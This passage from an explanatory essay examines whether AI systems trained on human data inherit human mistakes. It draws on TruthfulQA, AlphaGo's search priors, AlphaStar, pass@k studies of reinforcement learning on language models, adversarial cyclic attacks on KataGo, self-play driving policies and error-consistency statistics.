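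Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", which means acquiring abilities that none of the sources had. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. On this account, an imitator could have found TD-Gammon's play of the 4-4 only if some players already favoured it or if the imitator could piece it together from what they knew.

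### Imitative falsehoods

Researchers have tested language models directly for mistakes learned from people. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely given the model's training text. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck.

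The best model Lin and colleagues tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access managed 94%. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family scored 17 points lower than one about a sixtieth of its size. They attributed this to larger models being better at imitating text, including its misconceptions. To rule out a problem with the wording, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. GPT-3 wrongly said that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly said that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models did better on these altered questions.

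The scores exaggerate how often the models repeated misconceptions in general, because Lin and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. They also repeated the test at temperature 1, and larger GPT-3 models still did worse than smaller ones. But they compared models of different sizes and did not track which falsehoods became more or less common, so this is not the temperature test described above.

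The human score of 94% complicates the idea that imitation keeps only shared errors. The score comes from one participant, who cannot represent everyone, but few people seriously expect a broken mirror to bring seven years of bad luck. People who write about broken mirrors still tend to mention the superstition. A language model learns from texts, where a false claim can be the most common one even if most people know it is false.

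Later models largely overcame the problem. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reported that the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. Evans and colleagues had replaced the old multiple-choice test with a choice between one true and one false answer, after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the old test without seeing the questions. The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 68.9% on it, where guessing gives 50%, using only features such as an answer's length and number of negative words. High scores may therefore overstate how many misconceptions the models have overcome, although Evans and colleagues found little sign that models were exploiting the flaw in the old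 test.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from training after the imitation stage, including training on human ratings. Raters can mark down a superstition they do not believe, but probably not one they share. Evans and colleagues also found that larger models had begun to do better even without this later training, but were unsure whether this held when models wrote their own answers. Skill selection is one possible explanation, since a larger model may be better at recognising whether a question calls for fact or folklore.

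## The case that training on outcomes outgrows a human start

Training a model only to imitate people gives it no signal about where those people were wrong. Further training on results, such as won games or correct answers, can make it favor choices that few of them made. Supporters of this approach consider human data a workable starting point and expect search and reward to correct the mistakes it introduces.

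*Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for language models. A language model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of thousands. This allows so many possible outputs that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is extremely hard from a random start. Pre-training on human text gives the model fluent language and some habits of reasoning. The model can then search for better solutions than it would usually produce, and training on the successful ones makes them more likely. Because this data comes from the model's own attempts, Zeng and colleagues think the method could lead to superhuman performance.

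Training on outcomes can correct an error that most people share. In the invented chess position B, for example, a vote always picks a common mistake over the best move. A program that tries both moves and learns from the results can come to prefer the best move because it wins more often, but only if the program tries that move enough times for the difference to show.

### Move 37

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally against one of Lee's stones. Commentators took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it, according to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, considers the move evidence that the program could go beyond mimicking experts.

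Google put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 at one in 10,000. AlphaGo's prior came from a network that had first learned from human games, so the move probably started with about that probability in the search, but the search still selected it.

AlphaGo won the game, but one win does not prove that a particular move was good. Better evidence comes from KataGo, a later Go program that learned by self-play. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo's analysis recommends the same move 37, but after one other exchange of moves. But KataGo uses a similar kind of network and search, so it could share some of AlphaGo's errors.

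Lee's 78th move in the fourth game also had a one in 10,000 chance of being played, by Google's estimate, and it led to AlphaGo's only defeat of the match. The low prior may have kept AlphaGo from searching that move before Lee played it, although Google does not say so. Search can evidently overcome a prior this low, but may not always do so.

### How search overrules a prior

The formula that AlphaGo Zero used, which was almost the same as in earlier versions of AlphaGo, shows what a move with a low prior has to overcome. In each simulation the program follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. U is a bonus for exploration:

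U = c · P · √T / (1 + N)

P is the move's prior, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total visits to all moves in the position, and c sets how much the program explores. After 1,600 simulations, √T is 40, so an unvisited move has a bonus of 0.004c if its prior is 0.0001 and 4c if its prior is 0.1.

An untried move starts with a Q of 0, the value of an even game. Suppose c is 1 and the search has so far spent every simulation on a favourite with a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.05. It would first try a move with a prior of 0.1 after about ten simulations, but would not try one with a prior of 0.0001 until it had run more than 250,000. If the favourite's average were −0.05, the search would try the low-prior move after about 300 simulations, because that move's starting value of 0 would be higher than the favourite's average.

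AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds during training, so 250,000 would take about a minute. A program with two hours for a game has time for this at important moments. AlphaGo Lee ran on different hardware and evaluated positions differently, but long searches would have helped it in the same way. Once the search has tried a rare move, Q rises if the move leads to good positions, and the prior then matters much less.

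*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) describes this kind of search as a compromise between high value and closeness to the prior. The search approximates the policy y that maximises

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with the sum taken over all moves a

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) gives the weight as

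λ = c · √T / (A + T)

where A is the number of possible moves. In a long search this is close to c/√T, so the pull of the prior fades as the search continues.

Some worked numbers show how much correction this allows. Take a position with 361 possible moves and c = 1. A favourite has nearly all the prior and a rare move has 0.0001, but the rare move is better. If the search knew both values exactly, the formula would give the rare move these shares:

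| Simulations | λ | Rare move better by 0.1 | Rare move better by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.020 | 80% | 0.02% |
| 240,000 | 0.002 | 98% | 80% |

So a short search can correct a large mistake in the prior while barely changing a small one. Human errors that only slightly worsen the expected result, such as slotting with a 4-1 in backgammon, should be the hardest to remove. The table also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that a move's value is unknown until the search tries it.

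Designers can use the same formula to preserve human habits. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), the prior comes from human data and is an "anchor policy" that the program should stay near. A very large c makes the program play like the people it imitates, and a c near zero makes it choose the move with the highest estimated value. With c in between, the program can play better than the anchor policy and still resemble it.

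### Moves the search never tries

AlphaGo Zero's network learns to match the search probabilities, which depend on how often the search visited each move. An unvisited move gets a target of zero. Training then lowers the move's prior probability, which makes the next search even less likely to try it, so a good move can go undiscovered indefinitely. This can happen whether the low prior came from human games or from the program's own early play.

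To counter this, Silver and colleagues added random noise to the prior during self-play:

P = 0.75p + 0.25η

Here p is the network's probability for a move and η is the move's share of the noise. The noise tends to fall on a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.0001 receives a tenth of the noise, its P rises to about 0.025, and its bonus after 1,600 simulations is about c instead of 0.004c. Over millions of games, this gives the search a chance to try many neglected moves, and it can still reject the bad ones.

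The noise applies only to the position in which the program is about to move, not to the positions it searches further ahead. A neglected move may need several precise follow-up moves before its strength shows. If the network undervalues those too, the program will rate the first move as bad even after trying it.

### AlphaStar

This problem is far worse in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of what their opponent does. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, chose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, thousands of times per game. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it will do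 worse, and it is very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions that would make them useful.

AlphaStar therefore used human games in three ways. It began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitation policy's. It was also sometimes rewarded for following a strategy sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player built structures.

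Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use contributed:

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving the imitation policy added | 1,400 |
| With human strategies added as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" opponent scores 418, so the agent without human data barely learned to play. The training runs in the top and bottom rows differ only in whether they used human data, so they are better evidence about the effect of a human start than AlphaGo Zero's matches against its predecessors. But the runs covered one map and one match-up and stopped after 10 billion steps, so they do not prove that an agent could never learn StarCraft from scratch.

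Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) concludes that, without prior knowledge, a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in such a complex game. But the human start was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation. The researchers then introduced a penalty that kept returning the system to human strategies, and this added another 380 points.

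The finished program became better than most of the players it had learned from. After imitation it ranked above 84% of human players, and after 44 days of further training it ranked above 99.8%. It was not clearly better than the best players. Its highest rating for any of the game's three races was 6,275, slightly below the 6,336 of Dario Wünsch, a professional who worked on the project.

AlphaStar may also have inherited a human limitation. Its controls let it select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can, and aim more accurately at places outside its current view. Vinyals and colleagues report that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". If so, AlphaStar overlooked options because the people it imitated did not have them. The evidence is a professional's impression of its play. A proper test would need an agent of similar strength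 trained without human data, and the team's was much too weak.

Diego Schwimer, a professional StarCraft II player, found AlphaStar's strategies and style entirely its own, but Grzegorz Komincz, also a professional, could still spot weaknesses. Both impressions can be right, because a program can develop unusual strategies and still have blind spots.

### Language models and pass@k

Language models can learn from outcomes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem, and a verifier awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training adds abilities or only makes a model likelier to give correct answers it could already produce.

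They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem has a probability p of being right, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k shows whether the model can solve the problem at all. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 10% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

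Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models they started from usually caught up and overtook them as k grew. On a mathematics test called Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. A smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, changed as follows while it trained on 2,000 competition problems:

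| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same starting model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition at least once. A version of it from a different training run solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind one starting model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved from a different set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

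Yue and colleagues write that starting models consistently overtake trained ones, but their comparison of six training algorithms does not fully support this. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, all six trained models still led the starting model by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points at 256 attempts. The model trained with Reinforce++ was slightly ahead on all three sets of problems. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model failed four that its starting model could solve, but solved one that the starting model could not.

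Yue and colleagues suggest that the starting model's prior makes training possible but also limits it. The model learns only from answers it produces. GRPO, a common algorithm, generates a group of answers to each problem, often eight, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A correct answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear in only about one group in 1,250, so training would rarely reinforce it, much as a Go program learns little about moves it doesn't try.

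Even if this explanation is right, training on outcomes can correct more shared errors than voting, because a verifier rewards the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one. Errors are most likely to survive on problems where the model almost never produces the right answer. Yue and colleagues did not check how many of these errors were also human errors.

Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend what it could solve. The trained model stayed ahead of its starting version at every k tested. The stronger model evidently supplied reasoning that the weaker one rarely or never produced, though it could also pass on its mistakes.

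### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers of language models sometimes add a penalty like AlphaStar's, so that training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀)

where π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. For whole answers y with reward r(y), the best policy under this rule is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

With rewards of 1 and 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). If a correct answer starts with a probability of one in 10,000, training with a β of 1 raises that only to about 2.7 in 10,000, so the model keeps making the same mistake even though the verifier marks it wrong. With a β of 0.1, the probability rises to about 69%. An answer that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever the value of β. The formula also assumes that training finds the best policy, which it may fail to do if the model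 never samples the right answer.

A penalty may not protect rare solutions that the starting model already had. When Yue and colleagues used one with β = 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower. AlphaStar's penalty, by contrast, preserved human strategies and made the agent much stronger. Whether a penalty helps therefore seems to depend on the task and on how researchers apply it, but one setting in one experiment is not enough to say more.

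### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would let a model surpass its starting version. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. They also penalized the model for moving away from its starting policy, but they periodically replaced that policy with a recent version of the model, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed without tying it permanently to its human start. If the result holds generally, long training can remove some errors that the starting model always makes.

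*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question, provided that training follows a curriculum, a planned order of problems that usually runs from easier to harder. A curriculum could help because a model that sometimes solves an easier problem can learn from those successes. What it learns may then let it solve a harder problem, including one where all its earlier attempts would have failed.

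The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so it would usually fail a pass@256 test of that problem. When a trained model solves a problem that its starting model always failed, the training may have created the ability or made a very rare success common.

The difference matters less than it may seem. If we count everything a model could eventually produce as already in it, then move 37 was already in AlphaGo's prior, because a program choosing moves at random from that prior would have played it about once in 10,000 tries. AlphaGo needed search to find that the move was worth playing.

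Improvements to individual steps can also compound over a long answer. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the proof about 60% of the time. Training can therefore give a model a proof that it would almost never have completed before, even though it could already do each step. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems with known answers, so their results did not rule out the new proofs that AI systems found in 2026.

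## The case that training from scratch creates new blind spots

Training on outcomes can only correct mistakes in situations that come up during training. A program that plays against itself mostly reaches positions it steers towards. According to this view, a self-taught policy avoids copying human blind spots but develops its own in the positions it rarely reaches.

Suppose a certain kind of Go position arises in one self-play game in a million. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 4.9 million games would contain about five examples, probably too few to teach the network much. Misjudging such positions would hardly affect the program's results in self-play. But an opponent who knew how to create such a position could exploit the mistake in every game.

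Self-play can leave such weaknesses in a Go program because the program sees very few of the game's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. In theory, idealised self-play should remove them, since it converges on a Nash equilibrium, as Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). No opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

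### The cyclic attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, the self-taught program whose analysis supported AlphaGo's move 37, by training a second program to beat it. This attacker began with random play and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

Their first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, although the true figure was 1.2%. The attacker's network, which had trained on such games, estimated the attacker's chance at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%. A network of this kind can evidently judge these positions if it is trained on enough of them. That fits Wang and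 colleagues' explanation that the games were very different from those KataGo had played against itself.

The researchers blocked this trick with a rule about passing and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, stones of the same colour that connect along the lines of the board form a group. A group stays on the board as long as it has a liberty, an empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties until it can capture it, which usually decides the game.

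Beginners can often see the danger. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for only a few months might find. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often did not lower it until one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network does not detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

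More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the attacker | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million simulations take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Search can correct a bad prior if it reaches positions that the network judges accurately. Here the network misjudges the position until the capture is very close, so the search has to reach the capture itself. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and reran them with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

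The attacker played Go at about the level of a novice, and a co-author who was new to the game beat it. The results form a circle in which the attacker beat KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacker. Other researchers had argued that such circles become rarer as players get stronger, but this one involves a program far above human level.

A person can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, learned it from the attacking program's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS server, an independently run version of KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Players had been studying with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited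 the weakness before a program found it.

### Whether a human start would have helped

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat. People using the strategy have also beaten both, along with Sai and FineArt. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) adds Golaxy to the list.

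If any of these programs had started from human games, training from scratch could not be the only cause of the weakness. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo can't be used to test this because all three learned by self-play in the style of AlphaGo Zero. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, and neither paper reports whether they ever trained on human games. Tseng and colleagues say only that these two programs probably follow the same design principles as other Go programs.

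Tseng and colleagues mention another team's network that was also vulnerable in a set of cyclic positions. They describe its training together with that of a similar network, saying the two learned from games by programs and by people, so it is unclear whether this network learned from human games. Even if it did, it could have copied the weakness from the programs' games.

Training on human games might not have prevented the weakness. Such rings are rare in normal play, so a network that imitated people would see few of them. People probably handle rings well because they can trace the stones and count the liberties, and a record of their moves does not show that reasoning. A direct test would require training two programs in the same way except for the use of human data, then training an attacker against each with the same computing power. The cyclic attack is strong evidence that a self-taught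 program can have a blind spot that people lack, but until someone runs this test, it is only weak evidence that learning from people would have prevented it.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. In a run with as many games as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, that would be about 3,900 games. Within months the original attacker was losing almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move.

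Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. They trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | Simulations per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on cyclic positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91%, by the "gift" attack |
| Practice on cyclic positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
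| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back. That capture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the attacker's stones that should have died survives. KataGo's network even has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule. The attack works less well against deeper search. *Positional adversarial training* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pelrine repeated it against KataGo playing without search, but that several human attempts at 256 and 512 simulations failed.

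Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process. KataGo learned to beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but new ones could still beat it. The attackers all captured rings, varying details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to handle the rings it had trained on without learning what they had in common. The training did make attacks harder, since the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096.

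Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to test whether KataGo's network design made it vulnerable to cyclic attacks. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, so it might struggle with a large ring. In a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, distant parts of the board can affect each other directly. The transformer trained entirely on its own games until it could win two of three games against professionals, but it still lost to cyclic attacks. Even the original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 simulations.

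So the weakness can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may explore little. But they say the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. Every program they attacked had learned by self-play, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

### Practice on outside positions

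KataGo's developers had used outside positions before, to repair a weakness in the opening. The weakness involved Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner sequence with a great many variations, some of which require an unusual move to avoid falling behind. If the prior for that move is very low, self-play may never correct the mistake.

KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which human and other outside data made up 5% to 10% of the training. The developers used this data to choose starting positions for self-play. In some positions they also added a "hint", which made the search look more deeply at a surprising move that might be good. KataGo still played the games itself, so the outside data affected which positions and moves it examined but did not label the best move. If a hinted move was a human mistake, KataGo could learn to reject it.

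In some cases, the new networks may have been slightly weaker than the old ones in head-to-head games. The developers suggest this is because the new networks also had to learn to handle shapes that rarely appear when KataGo plays itself. They hoped the networks would do better against other opponents but had not yet tested this. Games between versions of KataGo are a poor test of this, because if both programs seldom reach a certain kind of position, their games will seldom show how badly they play it.

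Wang and colleagues regard the flying dagger problem as solved in KataGo, while some other programs still play certain variations badly. KataGo also has hand-coded inputs that help it count liberties and read ladders, which AlphaGo Zero was slow to learn. But developers can only fix weaknesses they know about, and nobody had prepared KataGo for the cyclic attack.

### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

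In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 观察者网 (Guancha) put this head start at 18.5 points in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

Shin lost the first game. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), reports that KataGo's play on the third move was so unexpected that Shin wanted to ask for a restart. In the second game Shin played the flying dagger, which fills a large area early and leaves the stronger player less room to catch up. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an interview that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the sequence. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

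The organisers also limited KataGo to 20 seconds per move and did not let it search during Shin's turns, whereas Shin had five hours per game, as 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse believes they also turned down some settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games. Even so, it was probably far above human level. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a recent KataGo network needs only 64 simulations per move to reach that level, and a modern computer can run many more in 20 seconds.

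Shin's result was impressive. Morse says FineArt wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals with the same handicap. A player with a 10% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time.

But the match is weak evidence of a blind spot. Shin's lead shrank from about 18.5 points to 4.5 in the second game and 11.5 in the third. A stronger player who starts too far behind can lose this way without any particular weakness. If Morse is right, the flying dagger did not expose a weakness either, because Shin was playing the moves that KataGo recommends. To establish a blind spot, one would need to find a kind of position that KataGo repeatedly misplays and misjudges. Pelrine's games did this much more convincingly, since an ordinary difference in skill cannot explain a person giving KataGo nine stones and winning.

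Pelrine's wins also contradict PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, which called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin may have been the first to do so in an official match.

Shin's use of AI makes it harder to compare human and machine errors. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin spends more than ten hours a day with AI and that 37.5% of Shin's moves match its recommendations, compared with an average of 28.5%. If Shin and KataGo make the same mistake, Shin may have learned it from KataGo, much as backgammon experts adopted TD-Gammon's 2-1 split.

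### Errors and unfamiliar conventions

A self-taught policy can also do badly with people without making an error in the usual sense, because it has learned a different convention from theirs. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same. Copies of one program could settle on either side and earn the same reward, but a car that had learned to drive on the left would be dangerous on a French road.

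Go is different because a perfect strategy would hold up against any opponent. KataGo's handling of rings is therefore an error, not just a different convention. In cooperative games, researchers can look for the difference by testing a policy with copies of itself and with people. If it does well with copies and badly with people, an incompatible convention is a likely explanation.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies in a simulator. A policy earned 1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Nothing in this reward rules out driving backwards or on the wrong side. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies with the same reward and a small amount of human driving data. They first trained a network τ to imitate the human drivers, then trained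 the driving policy π to minimise

L + λ · KL(τ, π)

L is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, and λ sets the penalty for departing from the human drivers' behaviour. AlphaStar's training included a similar penalty, based on far more human data. In this case, 30 minutes of human driving was enough to make a difference when combined with the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving.

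The researchers tested the policies among copies of themselves and among vehicles that followed the recorded paths of human drivers:

| | No human data | 30 minutes of human data |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Collisions in human traffic | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Collisions in human traffic that were the policy's fault | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Leaving the road in human traffic | 0.6% | 1.4% |
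| Successful trips in human traffic | 96.7% | 96.8% |

The training runs were paired, one with human data and one without, so the human data is the likely cause of the drop in at-fault collisions. The policy trained without human data sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps, while the other policy waited for vehicles to pass. But the share of successful trips hardly changed, because the policy trained with human data left the road more often.

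The drop in collisions among copies suggests that the human data probably corrected some plain driving errors as well as teaching human conventions, since copies already share whatever conventions they have learned. The test in human traffic is also limited. Because the recorded vehicles cannot react, it measures how well a policy fits in with what drivers did on one occasion, but not how drivers would respond to it.

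Self-taught agents have had similar trouble in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. Cornelisse and colleagues cite earlier work in which such agents developed conventions that were consistent among themselves but worked poorly with people. When other researchers penalised agents for departing from human play, the agents coordinated better with human partners. More self-play would not necessarily have achieved this, because an agent that plays only against itself can't learn which of several workable conventions people use.

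## Measuring whether a model's errors are human errors

Thirty minutes of human driving data reduced the collisions caused by Cornelisse and colleagues' policies. This shows that the human data changed the policies, but not whether human drivers also make the remaining errors. To find out, researchers have to give people and a model the same tasks and compare their errors case by case.

Any two fallible judges will sometimes err on the same case by chance. Error consistency corrects for this, and researchers usually measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

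κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement means that both judges are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Expected agreement is what two judges with the same accuracies would reach if their errors were unrelated. Suppose people are right on 80% of items, a model is right on 90%, and both are wrong on 8%:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
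|---|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 78% | 2% | 80% |
| **People wrong** | 12% | 8% | 20% |
| **Total** | 90% | 10% | 100% |

Observed agreement is 0.78 + 0.08 = 0.86. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.26, or about 0.46. A kappa of 1 means the two always err on the same items, and a kappa of 0 means they do so only as often as chance predicts. A negative kappa means they tend to err on different items.

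*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. Imagine that one judge copies the other's result (right or wrong) on some items and answers independently on the rest. If the two judges are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of items copied. If their accuracies differ, kappa no longer equals that share. A model could produce the table above by copying people's results on 37.5% of items and erring on 4% of the others. Copying is only an aid to interpretation, since real judges can agree without it.

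Kappa also has an upper limit when accuracies differ. The model in the example errs on only 10% of items, so even if people shared all its errors, kappa would be 0.62. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.08. Kappa is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy much better than people has kept some of their mistakes. The share of the policy's errors that people also make is more informative, and in the example it is 80%, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

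### Image classifiers and people

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied this measure to image recognition. In one experiment, ten people and several neural networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An answer was right if it named the shape. The networks included CORnet-S, which is designed to resemble the primate visual system, and ResNet-50, a standard network.

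| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. But people named the shape about 78% of the time and ResNet-50 only 18%, which limits the kappa between them to about 0.12. The observed 0.068 is more than half of that maximum. The two networks were equally accurate, so their kappa of 0.711 had no such limit. The low human-model figures partly reflect the networks' low accuracy, and comparing them with 0.711 exaggerates how unrelated the networks' errors were to people's.

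A later and larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text, had the highest average kappa with people, at 0.281. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, scored 0.169, so greater accuracy did not always make a network's errors more like people's.

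On five of the sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the networks, and the errors of more accurate networks matched people's errors better. This may be partly arithmetic, because a smaller gap in accuracy allows a higher kappa. On the other 12 sets, the errors of more accurate networks did not match people's any better.

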